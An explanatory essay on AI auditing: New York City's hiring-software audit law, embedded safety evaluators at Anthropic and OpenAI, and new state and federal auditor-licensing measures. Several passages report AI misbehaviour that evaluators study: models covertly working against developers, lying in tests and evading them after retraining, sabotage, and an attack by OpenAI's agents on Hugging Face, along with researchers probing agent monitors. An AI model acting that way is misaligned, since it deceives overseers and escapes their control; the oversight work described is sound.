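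For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners, with backgrounds including statistics, software, human resources and law. The big management consultancies had stayed out of the market. Some interviewees conducted audits, while others prepared clients for them, advised on fixing problems, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Either the employer or the software vendor pays, but the interviews give no prices, so it is hard to tell whether a cheap audit differs from an expensive one. Two interviewees said wider advice on responsible AI paid better than help with the audit alone. For firms like theirs, the audit may be mainly a way to find consulting clients.

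Since the Enron scandal, American law has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Local Law 144 is looser. An auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop or use the software, or have a financial interest in either company, but the client can still choose the auditor, pay the fee and buy advice as well. Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with. The city doesn't approve auditors, whereas lawmakers in California, Illinois and Congress have considered licensing private auditors of frontier developers.

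The arithmetic is simple, so it is easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their company, Eticas, turned the law's tests into software. Getting reliable data is harder. Vendors often resist handing it over, and non-disclosure agreements can block access altogether. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

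This gives clients several ways to shape the result. An employer can limit the data to one region or period if the published summary explains why. It can also pool its records with those of other employers that use the same software. Gerchick and colleagues think reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses. Pooling is legal and saves work, but readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report.

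One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the guidance contains almost nothing on sampling, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results". Another auditor described a client that had no gender records and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is roughly half male and half female.

The interviewees also saw some benefits. A few clients had documented their AI systems and begun to discuss them across the company. One auditor said that some clients that had shared little data gave full access once early results suggested a problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, nevertheless concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing industry that made hiring fairer.

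### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives a fuller account. It appears on the blog of DCI, which sells these audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

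The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software. Most of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants would have had even more trouble complaining, since they may not know that software assessed them.

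The Comptroller also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found very little wrong, but the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations at the same companies, some involving the auditors' independence and others the data or the quality of the audit. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the recheck provides no evidence about employers that had not.

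The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of audits, checks that employers repeat their audits every year, and more use of the city's technical experts. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

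It isn't clear how much has changed since then. The city's web page on the law, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still refers employers to rules and guidance from 2023 and mentions no penalties. Timko and Schmidt report that the department may look for violations on its own initiative, but Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no such investigative powers.

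### Why so few audits appeared

Weak enforcement, employers' freedom to declare themselves exempt, and auditors' dependence on their clients could all have contributed to the outcome. Auditors' dependence on clients can't explain why most employers published nothing, because an employer that considers itself exempt has no need to hire an auditor. Some auditors must also have reported unfavorable results, because their clients would otherwise have had little reason to hide the reports.

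Auditors' dependence on their clients might explain the weak methods in the published reports. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. But clients may have withheld failed audits, and the rules are loose enough that an auditor with no need to please a client could have used the same methods.

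Weak enforcement and self-exemption are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the employer's website shows no audit. The 23 employers that said the law didn't apply to them are evidence of self-exemption, though they might have judged differently if they had expected an inspection. Software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools covered, which would have been wasted effort if they had expected no enforcement. But some auditors' clients had accepted that the law covered them, paid for an audit and still not published it. Of the two explanations, only weak enforcement, with its low risk of a fine, can account for those cases.

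The city could learn more by picking 100 employers at random from those without a published audit and inspecting how they use hiring software. If 60 were breaking the law, better enforcement would help a great deal. If only three were, the city would have to change the law's definition of covered software to get more audits. To test whether auditors' results depend on being chosen by the employer, the city could assign auditors at random to some employers, let others choose their own, and compare the impact ratios that the two groups of auditors report.

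## Anthropic and OpenAI: evaluators inside the companies

New York's auditors worked from whatever hiring data their clients gave them. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised some outside evaluators much broader access, close to what the companies' own employees have. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, often on its premises and computers, and can study a model while it is still in training. By late November each company had agreed terms with several evaluators, and the terms differed widely.

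### The pledges

In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the rate at which its models improve. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to match him. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman spoke of "employee-like access", and his promise followed public alarm at the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

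On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is weaker than Altman's promise, because a company could probably satisfy it with an auditor who never sees a model in training.

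The case for embedding evaluators is that outsiders can't learn everything they need from a finished model. Suppose a model lies in a test, and the developer retrains it until it passes. An outsider with only the final model sees a pass. An evaluator with checkpoints, the copies saved during training, can find out whether the model stopped lying or now lies in a way the test misses. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, faced this kind of limit when it tested GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats ARC Evals' warning that it couldn't judge the risks reliably without testing the final version and training the model further itself.

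These were the main arrangements at the end of November:

| Evaluator and host | Task | Who pays | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Red-teaming, tests of safeguards and alignment | Anthropic | Sells services built on Claude |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR's donors | Free use of models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Covert misbehaviour by models | Probably OpenAI | Sells other tests to developers |
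| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Probably OpenAI | OpenAI explored buying it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | METR's donors | Free use of models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Unclear | Second assessment planned for 2027 |

### Who pays

The consulting firm Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture bought in March, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, but it is unclear how much of Anthropic's planned investment will go to Accenture.

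Anthropic pays its own evaluator but wants pooled or government money to take over in the long run, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar arrangement. Anthropic is paying in the meantime because neither kind of funding exists yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

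Accenture could survive the loss of this contract. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its revenue, based on the quarterly figure of $18.72 billion in ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). Irregular has only a handful of clients, so it has far more to lose by displeasing one.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large firms, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Suppose Accenture earns $200 million a year from the evaluations and $1 billion a year from consulting on Claude. If a damaging report adds a 10% chance of losing both, its expected cost is $120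 million a year, of which $100 million comes from the consulting. A damaging report could also discourage Accenture's own clients from using Claude, even if Anthropic accepted the criticism.

Accenture's shares rose by 6.65% around the announcement. ABC Money's figures for profit and earnings per share imply roughly 616 million shares, so the rise added about $7.5 billion to the company's value. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors seem to have valued the deal for more than the fees, and may have seen a foothold in a new market. Accenture is free to sell embedded evaluation to other developers, who will look at how it treated the first one, whether they want an evaluator the public believes or a discreet one.

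METR takes no money from AI companies, so Anthropic pays nothing for the six people it has let in. OpenAI is probably paying Apollo, which generally charges clients a market rate, and Goodfire, which earns its income from this kind of work. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, may or may not charge a fee. OpenAI also gives Apollo and Transluce the computing power they need for their tests, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

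### What the evaluators may see

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known member |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for one narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
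| Third | Roughly an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access afterwards.

In September, Anthropic presented its partnership with Accenture as a way to embed evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. In October it gave that access only to METR, which it doesn't pay, and said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, which Anthropic does pay, therefore has less access than METR for now.

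The six METR staff at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR also works with other developers and it fears leaks. Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of the architecture when an assessment depends on them. The six also may not share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

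Developers have some grounds for caution. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

OpenAI has instead given each evaluator a narrow question. For its first assessment, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can choose what to search for, and can test checkpoints or read records of the model's attempts at tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this covers less than METR had proposed. The two have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

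Apollo will use its four-month pilot to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during use inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim affects how strongly the evidence supports the others. For example, if OpenAI's monitors have flagged no attempts, Apollo can't conclude much until it knows how good the monitors are. If there had been 20 attempts, a monitor that catches 90% of them would almost certainly have flagged at least one, but a monitor that catches 5% would have a 36% chance of missing all 20.

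Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, but Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mowshowitz considers checking compliance the main job of an embedded evaluator, and Anthropic's September announcement listed it as something such evaluators could do. A developer could pass all four assessments and still ignore a promise to delay a dangerous model.

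### Talking to staff

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. At OpenAI, Apollo may talk to people the company has approved. If anyone else approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive. Transluce can also talk only to approved researchers, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI.

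A longer approved list is much more likely to include someone who knows about a hidden fault. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff, five of whom know about one. If it approves 20 people at random, there is about a 10% chance that the list includes any of the five. With 200 people the chance is 67%. A real list wouldn't be random, and the company could include all five or leave them all off, depending on whether it wants the fault found.

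Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An engineer may mention a problem that nobody would have thought to look for in the records. She also pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Apollo can publish what it hears in conversation only if it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI confirms them in a formal statement. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks in March. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's records, it can report it. If the records are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

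The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer can misremember or hold a grudge, while the company must stand behind a formal statement. But it also gives OpenAI control over evidence that only its staff can supply. METR proposed in October that developers should allow private interviews with staff, and interviews that need the company's prior approval would not be private.

### The right to publish

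The companies and their evaluators argued most about publication. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. But a trade secret can also be evidence. How a company trained a model, for instance, may be both the company's most valuable information and the best explanation of why the model deceives people.

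The terms of METR's agreements with developers changed considerably in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers supplied their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. Each developer then approved which parts of that information METR could disclose.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to attack the systems that monitor its agents. The two researchers had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses they found, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal on their own what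 kind of information it had removed.

Under the October agreement with Anthropic, METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

The company gives up very little by granting this last right, and it helps readers a good deal. Suppose evaluators find ten faults and the developer removes three from the report. Readers who don't know about the redactions will think there were seven. If they learn that three are missing and that the evaluators object to two of the removals, they know roughly how much to trust the report. METR had already tried this in its review of Anthropic's report on how Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers.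 METR (2026) read the unredacted text and then assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI fall between METR's summer pilot and its agreement with Anthropic. Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods and conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't stop OpenAI from withholding material in the first place on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

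Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because those may include the company's most capable models, and the public has no other way to learn about them.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Most of the outside researchers who commented on OpenAI's programme thought it fell short of what Altman had promised. In October, METR had described the ideal as access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI counters that its assessors get checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The gap in access to these materials may be fairly small, since employees of a large company don't see everything either. But employees can usually talk to colleagues without permission, and they stay longer than six weeks or four months.

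The harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had worked closely with METR on its review of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders on safety. The three called the new terms a retreat from Altman's promise and said they would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after what Altman had said, he said, nobody had a good answer.

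Balesni was describing talks he had seen, although people who have just lost their jobs have a motive to criticise their employer. Apollo's published terms confirm that OpenAI has a say in who talks to the evaluators and what the evaluators publish. Mowshowitz adds that the dismissals could frighten the remaining staff. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders will probably hesitate before approaching Apollo, especially if Apollo then has to inform OpenAI.

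OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In early 2027, OpenAI intends to bring Transluce back for about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

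Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called METR's scope extremely narrow, but thought the four projects were a reasonable first step. That seems about right for the projects, but OpenAI had not kept its promise by the end of November. Its announcement tied the assessments to the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, left out Altman's pledge. California had also sued the company by then, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

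### How independent is METR?

METR is the main test of whether an evaluator can work without the developers' money. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and people at the trading firm Jane Street. Britain's AI Security Institute has also contributed, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million. In 2024 Apollo was seeking seven-figure donations, so donors have evidently become more generous, at least to the best-known evaluator.

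METR accepts free tokens from developers and describes the amount as significant. It uses them for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they cover some costs that it would otherwise pay from donations. By Anthropic's own test, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it reviews and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fails this test because Anthropic pays it and Accenture's staff rely on Claude. METR comes much closer to passing, but the free tokens make it slightly dependent in the same way.

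Doubts about METR's donors go back to its origins. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which apparently received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's two chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister. This personal connection doesn't show that anyone influenced a finding. METR has been a separate organisation since December 2023, and Open Philanthropy isn't among the donors METR names, though METR doesn't name them all.

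METR's rules bar it from accepting donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It also promises to disclose in each assessment any conflict of interest it has been unable to remove. The ban doesn't mention investors in a developer or relatives of its founders, so readers have to rely on the disclosures for those donors.

Evaluators who refuse payment may still get too little time or access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit reviewed what OpenAI's agents had done. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the three reviewers had split these up and read for eight hours a day on site, they would have had about seven seconds for each item.

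They handed much of the reading to AI agents instead, and acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analyses often left out key details or were wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones fairly takes this as a sign of an incomplete study, but the reviewers pointed it out themselves. A firm hoping for another contract would have had less reason to disclose the weaknesses of its own report.

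METR may also have bargained better because it doesn't depend on the developers' money. An evaluator that needs a fee to pay its staff can't easily refuse bad terms, whereas METR loses only the chance to do the work. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have given METR very different access even though its donors are the same in both cases, so the developer's willingness evidently matters a good deal too.

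An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access. Anyone can buy tokens for a public model, but only the developer can let outsiders study an unreleased one, and both companies choose which evaluators to admit. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

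So far METR doesn't seem to have softened its conclusions to keep its place at Anthropic. On 5 November it published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's risk report. NPR reports that METR's account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work alarmed people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation. This was awkward for Anthropic, which had just asked the industry to slow down. The review is an imperfect test of METR's independence, though, because evidence that Claude speeds up research may also impress customers and investors.

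METR is also small, with about 25 technical staff listed on its website, so a team of six takes up around a quarter of them. If all six signatories of the accord wanted a team that size, they would need 36 people. Accenture could supply them much more easily because it can train or hire hundreds, so having enough evaluators may mean accepting its conflicts of interest.

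## California, Illinois and Congress: licensed private auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own evaluators and set the terms, but American lawmakers have begun to limit that freedom. In 2026 California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, Illinois ordered the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, and members of Congress proposed a federal licence for the bodies that would assess the largest developers. Private organisations would do the checking in every case, and both states let developers choose and pay their auditors.

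| Measure | Status | What it does | Who must have an audit | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Sets up state criteria for private verifiers | Nobody | 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Makes AI auditors register | Nobody | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Requires a yearly audit of safety practices | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2028 |
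| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Requires a yearly audit and licenses private verifiers | Developers above set levels of revenue and spending | One year after it becomes law |

### Governments set the goal, private bodies check it

Several of these measures are based on the regulatory market, an idea that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in 2023. A government decides what result it wants, such as models that give almost no useful help to someone building a biological weapon. It then licenses private regulators, which work out how to test for that result. Each developer has to hire one of them but can choose which. The government checks the regulators and can take away the licence of any that let dangerous models through.

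Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. Developers may have trained two more generations of models by the time a legislature agrees on a test. Private regulators could change their tests in weeks, and competition should reward those that find better methods.

The non-profit Fathom has done the most to turn this idea into legislation. The California Senate Rules Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom also welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes Fathom's own proposal as milder than Hadfield and Clark's. Developers who opted in would get some protection from lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could punish a developer, whereas Fathom's could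 only refuse to certify it, and would lose income by doing so.

Whether the plan works depends on what the private verifiers compete over. Everyone gains if a verifier finds a faster way to measure the same danger. But a developer may prefer a verifier that overlooks faults, and a government that can't tell a quick test from a lax one will reward both.

### California's criteria and register

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. The criteria must also cover independence. An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee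 can't depend on the result. The agency must plan how to suspend or remove IVOs for reasons such as conflicts of interest, missing records or poor cybersecurity.

No developer has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

An early version of California's SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for audits. According to the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified the model that caused the harm, though the injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. Suppose this presumption cut a developer's expected legal costs from $50 million to $20 million. A certificate would then be worth $30 million to the developer, whether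 the audit was easy or hard. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in court. This makes developers much less tempted to seek an easy audit, but it also gives them much less reason to seek any audit.

The software industry group BSA objected that lawmakers should decide where independent verification is necessary before they build a system to govern the verifiers. California's order is unusual, since it is writing criteria for a service that the law doesn't require. But the criteria may be useful in Illinois, which will require competent auditors from January 2028. An auditor could cite its California designation as proof of competence, although the first Illinois audits may begin before California has designated anyone.

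The second law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is stricter about who can sell audits. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A hacking test like Irregular's probably falls outside the definition because it measures what a model can do.

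Registered auditors may not:

- audit a company if they have a financial, business or other tie to it that would be likely to impair their judgement
- audit their own work, such as a control they designed for the client
- assign someone who was responsible for the matter under audit as the client's employee in the past 12 months
- look for a job with the client while the audit is under way

The ban on business ties might stop Accenture from doing such an audit of Anthropic, because Accenture sells services built on Claude. The audit fee doesn't count as a forbidden tie. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law has no waiting period.

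The most useful rule may be that the auditor's report must list anything the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in access. But the auditor gives the report to the client, who isn't legally required to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate an auditor and remove it from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting.

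Neither law specifies how good an audit has to be. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only where suitable ones exist. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether the state should define an adequate audit. He also asked them whether developers of the most powerful systems should be required to accept embedded evaluators.

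### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

The Illinois bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. From January 2028, each of them must:

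1. Publish a framework that explains how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
2. Follow the framework.
3. Hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.
4. Give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted copies of anything the developer has published under the act.
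5. Publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid note-taking. It can also redact the copies it gives the state, though it must describe and justify what it removes as far as secrecy allows. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the act doesn't define "financial interest". As in California, the developer may pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

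The act's guaranteed access improves on the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI because a developer can't legally limit an auditor to documents it selects. But the developer also writes the framework that it has to follow. If one company promises to withhold any model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another sets its limit at 20%, both pass as long as they keep their promises. The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls, which may reveal careless management but won't make a weak promise any stricter.

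Illinois doesn't license or approve the auditors. The act fines the developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but sets no penalty for an auditor that does a poor job. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year, a developer that skipped it for five years would save $25 million in fees and pay at most $13 million in fines for the missing audits. Those fines alone would not persuade a company that cared only about money. The state's attorney general could add penalties for other violations, such as failing to publish a report, and openly refusing an audit would embarrass the company.

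Compulsory audits can also become a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done only for show. Both views are consistent with the experience of New York City's hiring law, which suggests that requiring organisations to hire an auditor achieves little if the rules for the audit are loose.

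### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill is the closest to a regulatory market. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to committee on 23 July. Ted Lieu, another Democrat, called for a committee vote in September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers two sizes of frontier developer, judged over the previous three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion developing AI. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A research company that spent $3 billion developing AI and had $100 million in revenue would therefore come under the federal bill but not the Illinois act.

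Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework is good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it leaves technical standards to IVOs instead of fixing them in law.

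Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is very hard for an IVO to judge. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the expected harm is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet measure the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%, so two honest IVOs could disagree, and a developer with a free choice would hire the more optimistic one.

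A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license each IVO after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for its assessments. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to fall short. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence only if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

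This exception is clever because it gives the IVO a reason to warn in writing. An IVO that keeps quiet to please a client loses its defence if the problem comes to light. IVOs may respond by warning about everything, which would bury the serious faults, but the requirement to recommend an adequate remedy should discourage vague warnings.

According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas including auditing. Illinois could therefore lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

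### A scale for audits

A law that requires "an audit" could mean a week of reading documents or a year of experiments. AVERI, the non-profit that AIUC helps to fund, has proposed four assurance levels to tell such audits apart. Its founder, Miles Brundage, and colleagues describe them in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The levels differ in how much the auditor can see, how long the work lasts, and how far the conclusions depend on trusting the company.

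At the first level, an auditor examines particular systems with limited time and access, roughly as outside testers do now. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditing is continuous and strong enough to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. Governments would need something like this to enforce an AI treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

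A published level would help readers distinguish two reports that look alike, since they could see that one auditor had a week and the other had six months. But the level doesn't measure the auditor's honesty, and an auditor with excellent access can still leave out what it finds.

### What happened to credit ratings

Keller Scholl, a policy researcher, thinks that licensed auditors would do that. His main example is the credit-rating agencies, which Zeltser also compared with AIUC. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If an analyst doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. An agency that stayed strict would have lost business at once, while the penalties for lax ratings came about a decade later and never threatened any agency's survival.

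Scholl thinks AI could be worse in one respect, because strangers would bear much of the harm and buyers may therefore prefer a lightly checked service with more features. Someone who buys a building, by contrast, wants strict fire codes. One of Scholl's readers added that the rating agencies could at least read every loan in a bundle, but nobody can yet read most of what happens inside a model.

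To prevent rubber-stamping, Fathom would let the government revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO's clients fall short of the government's standards. Scholl answers that the rating agencies had government approval too. He also doubts that a government would revoke a licence. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, governments avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few were left.

The analogy is strong on incentives but doesn't prove that licensing must fail. The FRONTIER Act would require proof of independence and would require that verifiers lose their licences in certain cases. But the Under Secretary would have to discover that a verifier missed something, and a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for years.

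Letting developers choose their auditors causes problems even if all the auditors are honest. Suppose each of three IVOs independently has a 20% chance of passing a developer that should fail. If the developer can try them in turn and show only the best result, it has a 49% chance of passing. If all three must publish their verdicts and all must approve, the chance falls to 0.8%. The Illinois act helps by making a developer publish any audit report it receives, but the developer could still drop a critical auditor before the report is finished or hire a different one the following year.

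### What an honest report costs the auditor

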